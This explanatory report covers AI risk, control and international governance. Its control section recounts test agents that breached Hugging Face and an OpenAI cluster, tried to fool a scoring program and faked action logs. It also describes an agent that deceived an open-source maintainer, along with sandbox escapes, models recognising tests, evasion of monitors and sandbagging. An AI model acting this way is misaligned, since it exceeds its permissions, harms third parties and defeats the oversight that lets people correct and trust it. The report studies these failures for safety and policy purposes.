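If frontier models stopped improving, most of the cyber threat would remain, because attackers already have models as capable as GLM-5.3 and nobody can recall them. Open-weight models would probably catch up within a year, and defenders would lose their head start. But attackers would also stop gaining new abilities, so well-maintained software should slowly become safer as developers fixed the backlog of vulnerabilities. Devices that no longer receive updates would stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them.

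A slowdown would also leave the weaknesses in encryption in place, since they are in the mathematics and another developer could find them with existing models. Armed forces would still have systems such as Maven and could still approve targets too quickly. A slowdown would do most to limit the biological threat, if today's models still can't replace laboratory skill, and the threat to hidden nuclear weapons, which depends on tracking abilities that no country is known to have.

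## Can developers keep capable systems under control?

People could lose control of AI systems even if defenders stopped every attacker who used AI. The reasons to expect this come largely from theory about capable systems with unintended aims, but developers and outside evaluators can now test parts of that theory by observing how models behave.

### What counts as evidence

Developers get most of their evidence about control from tests. They give a new model the same tasks as its predecessor, including some that it can complete only by breaking a rule, and count the violations. A falling rate is evidence of better control, but tests cover only the problems researchers have thought of. Behaviour in real use matters more, because that is where the harm happens, but developers can't count the misbehaviour their monitoring misses. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*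 (2026) describes how OpenAI combines both kinds of evidence with AI auditors that try to provoke misbehaviour. The auditors can show that a problem exists, but not how often it would occur in normal work.

A test is also useful only while it measures what its designers intended. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, its score is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

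### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to see what its models could do, so it left off many of the safeguards on the models its customers use. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

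Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in software that the agents shared, and others found it. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the agents' behaviour for METR. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

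The agents divided the work. One issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the "collective". On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in.

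The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test's scoring program worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read that the test would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the attack gained them nothing and they could have cheated successfully days earlier.

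Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One hesitated to harm a real company, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". Others refused to take part. The agents also experimented with faking the record of their actions to deceive the scoring program. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, all small and obvious trials. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

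Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. It published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR published its investigation.

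Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. The number of agents comes from a simple text search and is fairly reliable, but the descriptions of motives depend more on the AI's summaries, which were often written from the attackers' point of view.

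### Warning or security failure?

Some specialists regard the break-in as a failure of ordinary security. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular says OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*. OpenAI's findings support him. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI also did not monitor the test with its software that reads models' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

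OpenAI says the monitoring it was using in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse.

Others see the incident as a warning of worse to come. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Her figure is an impression of how far things have gone, not a probability. She was unsure whether there would be another warning before it was too late. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". In response, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

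Poor security explains why the agents succeeded, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Other incidents point to the same tendency, though they involved no escape. The UK's AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for a test. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. When someone noticed the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Unlike most of the Hugging Face agents, it was deceiving people. In other tests, a contractor gave models internet access by mistake, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI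 companies.

Transformer notes that all the incidents it describes happened during tests of hacking ability, on models without their usual safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often customers' models misbehave. Better barriers and monitoring would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but the incidents are stronger evidence that such measures would not remove the tendency that led to it.

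### Fewer violations in newer models

Later test results are encouraging. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Mythos 5.2 (released in November) in 3.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

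Test results vary widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports how often models cheated to raise their scores in tests by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and two Claude models in 4.1%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but a gap between 1% and 60% is hard to dismiss. In another Gray Swan test, attackers tried to take over models by hiding instructions in the material the models read. They succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most careful developers may therefore be getting better at control while much of the industry is not.

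A low violation rate in tests also doesn't rule out rare failures. If 1,800 independent runs produced no violations, a researcher could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 600. A company that launched 30,000 agents could still expect up to 50 violations. The Hugging Face agents also did not act independently, since one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others. A test that counts how often single agents misbehave could therefore miss most of the danger.

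### When models recognise the test

Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a UK government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

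A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its test runs and never breaks a rule in those. All the violations then come from the remaining runs, so if v is the measured violation rate, the rate when the model does not suspect a test is

v / (1 − a)

With a measured rate of 3.1%, the rate in unrecognised runs would be 6.2% if the model recognised half the runs, and about 78% if it recognised 96%. The 78% figure is a worst case. It combines results from two different tests, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may be unsure, or may behave the same either way. But the measured rate doesn't rule out the worst case. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

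An older experiment indicates that the worst case is unlikely. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a situation as fake or suspicious. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Recognising tests therefore explained some of the model's improvement, but not all of it. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on Mythos 5.2 to know whether the same is true of that model.

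A test can also be inaccurate because the model recognizes it and behaves worse than it would in real work. In an OpenAI study described by RBC-Ukraine, models that reasoned more about how developers would grade them followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A model that thinks nothing real is at stake may break rules it would otherwise follow.

### Oversight is getting harder

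When tests become less reliable, developers depend more on monitoring models in use. AISI reported in December 2026 that this is getting harder too. Frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing down their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When AISI told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than the institute expected. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

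This weakens OpenAI's assurance that its monitoring would now catch a similar attack. The Hugging Face agents wrote out their plans, including plans to cheat, and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, but a later model with the same plan might write much less of it down.

People also have more work to check. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November that the average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year (Inc. Russia, 2026). They warned that companies will have to hand more of the checking to AI, and that any errors it misses could affect the next generation of models.

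### How far alignment training carries over

Developers would need less oversight if they could train models to behave well in situations that nobody had foreseen. Some training does carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. But when the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it improved on that test and not on separate audits, apparently because it had learned how to handle the cases without learning the reasons for handling them that way.

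Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment covers more of Anthropic's work than one set of experiments does, so the success with ethical advice may be the exception.

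Unwanted habits can carry over as well. OpenAI trains some models to share work with other agents, and it believes this is why agents without permission to communicate began leaving each other messages. During one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised messages and complex cheating became more common, and training rewarded some of the cheating.

OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that if this training consists mostly of cases that resemble the break-in, it could prevent a repeat without preventing a different kind of incident. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it is prioritising more general methods.

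### Much more capable systems

AISI's leaders told the prime minister they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems, though they did not claim the safeguards would fail. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, and a current model may behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting correction.

Good behaviour may also improve more slowly than the possible damage grows. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it called the model its "best-aligned" so far but said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because it was so capable. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who takes climbers to more dangerous places than a novice could. The rate of sandbox violations fell almost 13-fold, from 39%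 to 3.1%, but the total risk would still have grown if one violation by a later model could do 20 times as much damage.

Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview's misbehaviour came from attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than from a hidden goal. The Hugging Face agents fit that description too. The evidence so far therefore mostly concerns systems that go too far to complete a task. It is much less useful for predicting whether future systems will want to stop people from correcting them.

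Optimists attribute the Hugging Face break-in to the absence of safeguards and monitoring, so they should change their minds if a serious incident occurs in ordinary use with all of these running. They should also worry if agents begin to hide their plans from people as persistently as the Hugging Face agents tried to fool the scoring program.

Pessimists should worry less if violations stay rare in new models after researchers suppress the models' ability to recognise tests. They should also reconsider if training on general principles keeps reducing misbehaviour in unrelated situations as models become more capable, or if auditors can reliably find hidden aims that another team has planted in a model. Researchers could run all three experiments within a year, but most would need access to a frontier model's internals, and pessimists are unlikely to trust results that only its developer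 can check.

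## Can governments agree on limits and check them?

Governments also have trouble trusting each other. A state that holds back its own developers usually can't see what its rivals are training, so it has to rely on their promises or find a way to check them. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the main week of the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By early December, governments had not agreed on any limit to AI development or system of inspections.

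### From the UN panel to the Security Council

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Its 40 members, who include two American and two Chinese scientists, serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may get it too late. The panel counted more than 40 types of tools for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that few people measure whether they work. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

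Governments took up the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva (United Nations, 2026). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Their presence gave the talks legitimacy but little influence over the development of frontier AI. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

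On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a more demanding text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

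Twenty states and the European Commission backed the Call that day, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan were not among them. By about 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had backed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The Call cannot itself make testing "mandatory", because only a legislature or regulator can compel a company to test its models, and the signatories did not commit to passing such a law.

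The Security Council debated AI on 23 September. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while Fu Cong wanted China's preferred global framework "at an early date", according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*. A few days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. In a framework convention, states agree on aims first and negotiate specific duties later. The second step can be slow. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. They moved faster on the ozone layer, adopting a convention in 1985 and limits on ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987.

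### The line between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's government confirmed the agreement a day later. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI".

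US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

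The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. A government can't warn anyone about an incident that its own developers haven't noticed, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both countries would therefore need rules requiring companies to report incidents quickly. The channel will also work only if officials answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

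Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control. Even a formal promise would be hard to check, because a targeting system that recommends strikes can look the same from outside as one that orders them, and an army could switch between the two with a software update.

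### Paris and Bridgetown

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought companies into the diplomacy. On 9 November he hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and presented the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed that day, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

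ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will put non-sensitive results in a public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access and build ways to shut their models down. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

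The last point matters to small states. Mottley said in Bridgetown that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. But Barbadian courts would struggle to collect from a company in California without an agreement between governments.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The shutdown promise also has a gap, because Mistral publishes open-weight models and can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. Macron later proposed enforcing the text's principles by making their acceptance a condition for access to markets. By then, on 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

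UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He made the request in a video message to the Bridgetown summit, which was held by the UN and Barbados. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

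Guterres also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These proposals complement the $3 billion fund Guterres was promoting. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework.

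### What the texts share and what they leave out

The table also includes the New Delhi declaration from February, because the United States and China both endorsed it.

| Text | What comes first | Who supported it, and when | Notable absences | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | Sharing AI's benefits | 88 countries and international organisations (21 February) | – | No, its measures are voluntary |
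| UN panel's report, July | Shared evidence | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | – | No, it makes no policy demands |
| Call for Control, September | Testing before release, and a possible international institution | 20 states and the European Commission (21 September); 32 and the Commission (about 20 November) | US and China (September) | No |
| US–China agreement, September | Incident alerts and dialogue | Two states (25–26 September) | Everyone else | A political promise, without published procedures |
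| Paris Call, November | Common evaluation and incident reporting | 6 states and 10 companies (9 November); 17 and 10 (about 20 November); 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders (23 November) | US, China, Google and Meta (9 November) | No timetable or penalties |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November | Investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | No list of signatories; about 150 people expected | – | No |

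The Call for Control, the Paris Call and Guterres's plan all include independent testing, incident reporting and shared standards. Bessent's plans for the American dialogue with China include weaker forms of testing and reporting. Governments could build on this overlap without first agreeing on whether AI is about to advance very rapidly, because testing and reporting would also help with ordinary cyberattacks.

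The texts that the two leading powers have joined are the weakest. The New Delhi declaration has the widest support, but Business Standard reports that it relies on voluntary measures led by industry. The Call for Control is much more specific, but neither power had signed it when it was published.

International efforts to govern AI largely leave out military use. The resolution that created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue bars both from discussing it, and the organisers of the Bridgetown summit left it off the agenda. The Call for Control requires only that AI follow international law. Guterres supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but the countries best able to build them have not accepted one.

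None of the texts limits how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use. The Call for Control comes closest with its capability thresholds, but it doesn't say what they would be or whether developers would have to stop when they reached them. Its testing requirement also applies only before deployment, so it could have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

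### Counting chips and declaring training runs

If governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without permission, inspectors could begin by tracking the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory and record every sale, which would expose a large stockpile or a suspicious series of purchases. But a cheat could smuggle chips through front companies, make its own in an undeclared factory, or use some of the many chips sold before the register began. The register also wouldn't show what anyone was doing with the chips.

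For that, developers would have to declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors could compare each declaration with the chips the developer owns. The number of chips a run needs is

N = C / (s × u × T)

where C is the total number of operations, s is the number a chip can perform per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and T is the length of the run in seconds. For a run of 10^26 operations over 100 days, on chips that perform 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40% of that speed, N is about 29,000. A developer that owns 60,000 such chips and declares one run of this size must account for the other 31,000.

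A developer could claim its chips were serving customers, or divide one large training run into several that each fall below the limit. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch such lies. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were working on, and the developer would have to show that its declared training produced that copy. Inspectors could check this by repeating a short stretch of the training.

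They would not have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors pick n at random, their chance of finding at least one of those chips is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are used to break the rules, inspecting a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so they would miss any violations in an undeclared data centre. The saving mechanism would also have to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

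### Inspecting data centres and testing models

Satellites can help find undeclared sites. Including cooling, 29,000 chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, which exceeds the electricity use of 30,000 American homes. A site that large needs power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. Inspectors on the ground could then measure its electricity use and the traffic between its chips. The traffic could help them tell whether the chips are training a model, because ordinary training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups.

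A developer could spread a training run over many smaller sites, though this would slow it down, or hide chips inside a military base. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognize from outside, because much of the work is running a model to produce answers and then scoring them, which can look like a chatbot serving many users. Governments would also worry that inspectors were spies, so they might accept meters on power and network cables but refuse to let anyone read the code.

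Evaluators could test a finished model directly for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping design a pathogen, whatever method or amount of compute produced them. A digital fingerprint of the model's parameters could later show whether the developer was using the same version. The simplest way for a developer to evade these tests is to keep its most capable model secret and submit a weaker one. A developer could also train a model to hide its abilities during testing. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models that performed normally on general tests but hid dangerous knowledge unless the user supplied a password. A model that recognises an evaluation might also hide its abilities without its developer's help.

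A state would find it harder to evade all four methods together than any one alone. To train a large model in secret, it would have to obtain unregistered chips, power them without attracting attention and then keep every user of the model quiet. Whistleblowers are valuable because an engineer may know about a hidden site that no satellite has found. How much protection these methods give depends on how large a training run must be before it is dangerous.

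### Why compute limits weaken

As Barnett warns, better algorithms keep shrinking that size. If efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, a fixed limit of C operations allows as much capability after t years as

C × k^t

operations would have bought at the start. At the three- to sixfold yearly gains that Genewein and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^26 operations would be worth between 27 and 216 times as much after three years. To keep capability from rising, governments would have to lower the limit by the same factor.

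One threshold has already become outdated in this way. In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If it had stayed in force, it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Kaplan says took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A limit could still slow progress. The compute used to train frontier models has grown more than fourfold a year, and algorithms improve three- to sixfold, so developers gain the equivalent of 12 to 24 times as much compute annually. Freezing the size of training runs would leave only the gains from algorithms. This would remove roughly half the growth, measured in doublings, as long as AI did not speed up research on algorithms. Governments could also limit the compute available for experiments, as MIRI's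 plan would in effect do, but that would burden far more scientists.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who want an international AI agency often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors look for something physical and fairly stable. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Those amounts stay the same from year to year, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls about threefold annually. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A thief can copy a model's parameters without removing anything, so inspectors who checked the original would find nothing missing.

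Chips are a better match for uranium than models are, and in one respect they are easier to control, because very few countries can make advanced chips while many mine uranium. The number of countries that matter is also small, at least until open-weight models catch up. But most of the important actors in AI are private companies with commercial secrets, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes.

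A larger difference between AI and nuclear controls is that a strict limit on AI would take away much more civilian benefit than a limit on highly enriched uranium does. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons typically need around 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart. But the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking agent, and often one model can do both jobs. The IAEA's original bargain may still be useful, since countries accepted inspections partly in return for help with nuclear power. Poorer countries might accept safeguards on AI in return for reliable access to compute.

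Nuclear diplomacy was slow. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and the treaty that obliges most countries to accept full inspections came into force in 1970. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, but the IAEA gained stronger powers only in 1997. The agency aims to detect a diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material within a month. Detection at that speed would catch a 100-day AI training run before it finished, but if algorithms became three times as efficient within a year, the same run would then take only about 33 days.

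The IAEA is also a poor model for an agreement between the leading powers. Its full inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency that worked the same way would exempt the United States and China, which have most of the compute, from full inspections. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent.

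### Agreements between rivals

The case against a binding agreement starts with Trump's refusal to accept global controls, but it would survive a change of president. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if inspectors catch it. Cheating pays when the chance of detection, p, is below

G / (G + L)

If the gain from undetected cheating is four times the loss from being caught, inspectors need a better than 80% chance of catching the cheat to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the loss, they need more than 95%. A government that expects a take-off to make a lead decisive would want near-perfect inspections before it signed, which today's methods are far from providing. Slower progress would reduce the detection rate needed, because there would be less to gain from cheating.

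Rivals have nevertheless kept narrower agreements. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. The same year, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The ban worked partly because each side could detect violations from outside its rival's territory. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, which did not require either country to reduce its fleet.

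Trust sometimes grew from there. A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Those inspections came a quarter of a century after the hotline, and governments may not have that long to deal with AI.

The United States and China have already taken the first of these steps. The next steps could also be rules on conduct that each side can observe, such as reporting an agent that escapes onto the other's networks or testing open-weight models before release. Neither rule would require the United States to share its lead or China to admit foreign inspectors. These rules would do little to stop a secret training run. To do that, governments would need chip records and inspection tools, and these would have to work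 before governments want to sign a limit. Britain plans to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, which will bring American and Chinese leaders together.

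## Ranking global problems when the trajectory is unknown

When G20 leaders meet under Britain's presidency in 2027, they will have a few hours at most to discuss AI. Negotiators, inspectors and money are scarce too, so governments have to choose which problems to tackle first without knowing whether AI progress will slow down, continue or accelerate sharply. They can still choose sensibly if they work out what they would lose from each choice on each trajectory.

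### The most important problem may not come first

Six criteria help decide whether a global problem should come first:

- severity, or how much harm it would do and to how many people;
- likelihood, which can differ greatly between trajectories;
- reversibility, or whether people could repair the damage afterwards;
- the time governments need to prepare;
- cross-border reach, since a state can deal with some serious problems alone;
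- whether action would work.

Severity, likelihood and effectiveness combine in a simple test. Suppose a problem would cause a loss L, and a measure costing c would prevent a share e of that loss. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of the problem, p, is high enough:

p > c / (eL)

If the loss is 1,000 and a measure costing 5 would prevent half of it, governments should act when the probability of the loss is above 1%. If the measure would prevent only 5% of the loss, they should act only when the probability is above 10%. A terrible danger that nobody knows how to reduce can therefore rank below a smaller one with a cheap remedy, although the larger danger may still be the best subject for research.

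The most important problem is the one with the most at stake, but governments should start first on the one they can least safely postpone. Suppose one danger would cause a loss of 100 in 2035 and takes two years to prepare for, while another would cause a loss of 30 in 2031 and takes five. Governments could leave the larger danger until 2033, but they would have to start on the smaller one now. Replacing the internet's encryption is urgent for this reason, even though other dangers could kill far more people. If the date is unknown and the harm would be irreversible, governments should plan for an early date, because they would get no second attempt.

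### How the stakes differ between trajectories

Two surveys from mid-2026 give a rough idea of severity and likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel that included AI experts to estimate harms under slow and rapid progress to 2030. "Slow" means AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* asked about benefits. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

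| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Cybercrime is a large problem either way, but the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. Rapid progress also brings much larger benefits. A catastrophe would kill at least 10% of people, or 830 million at today's population, so raising its probability by eight percentage points adds at least 66 million expected deaths. Preventing 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases would save nearly 60 million lives if it continued from 2050 to 2100. This comparison is crude because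 a catastrophe could kill far more people and AI could also prevent many other deaths. Still, on these figures, measures that reduce the danger without giving up the medical benefits look much better than simply choosing between fast and slow progress.

### When proof comes too late

Governments would like better evidence than forecasts before they commit themselves. But it may come too late to act on, which is the United Nations panel's evidence dilemma. If clear evidence will arrive in E years, the response takes P years to prepare and the harm begins in H years, waiting for the evidence means acting too late when

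E + P > H

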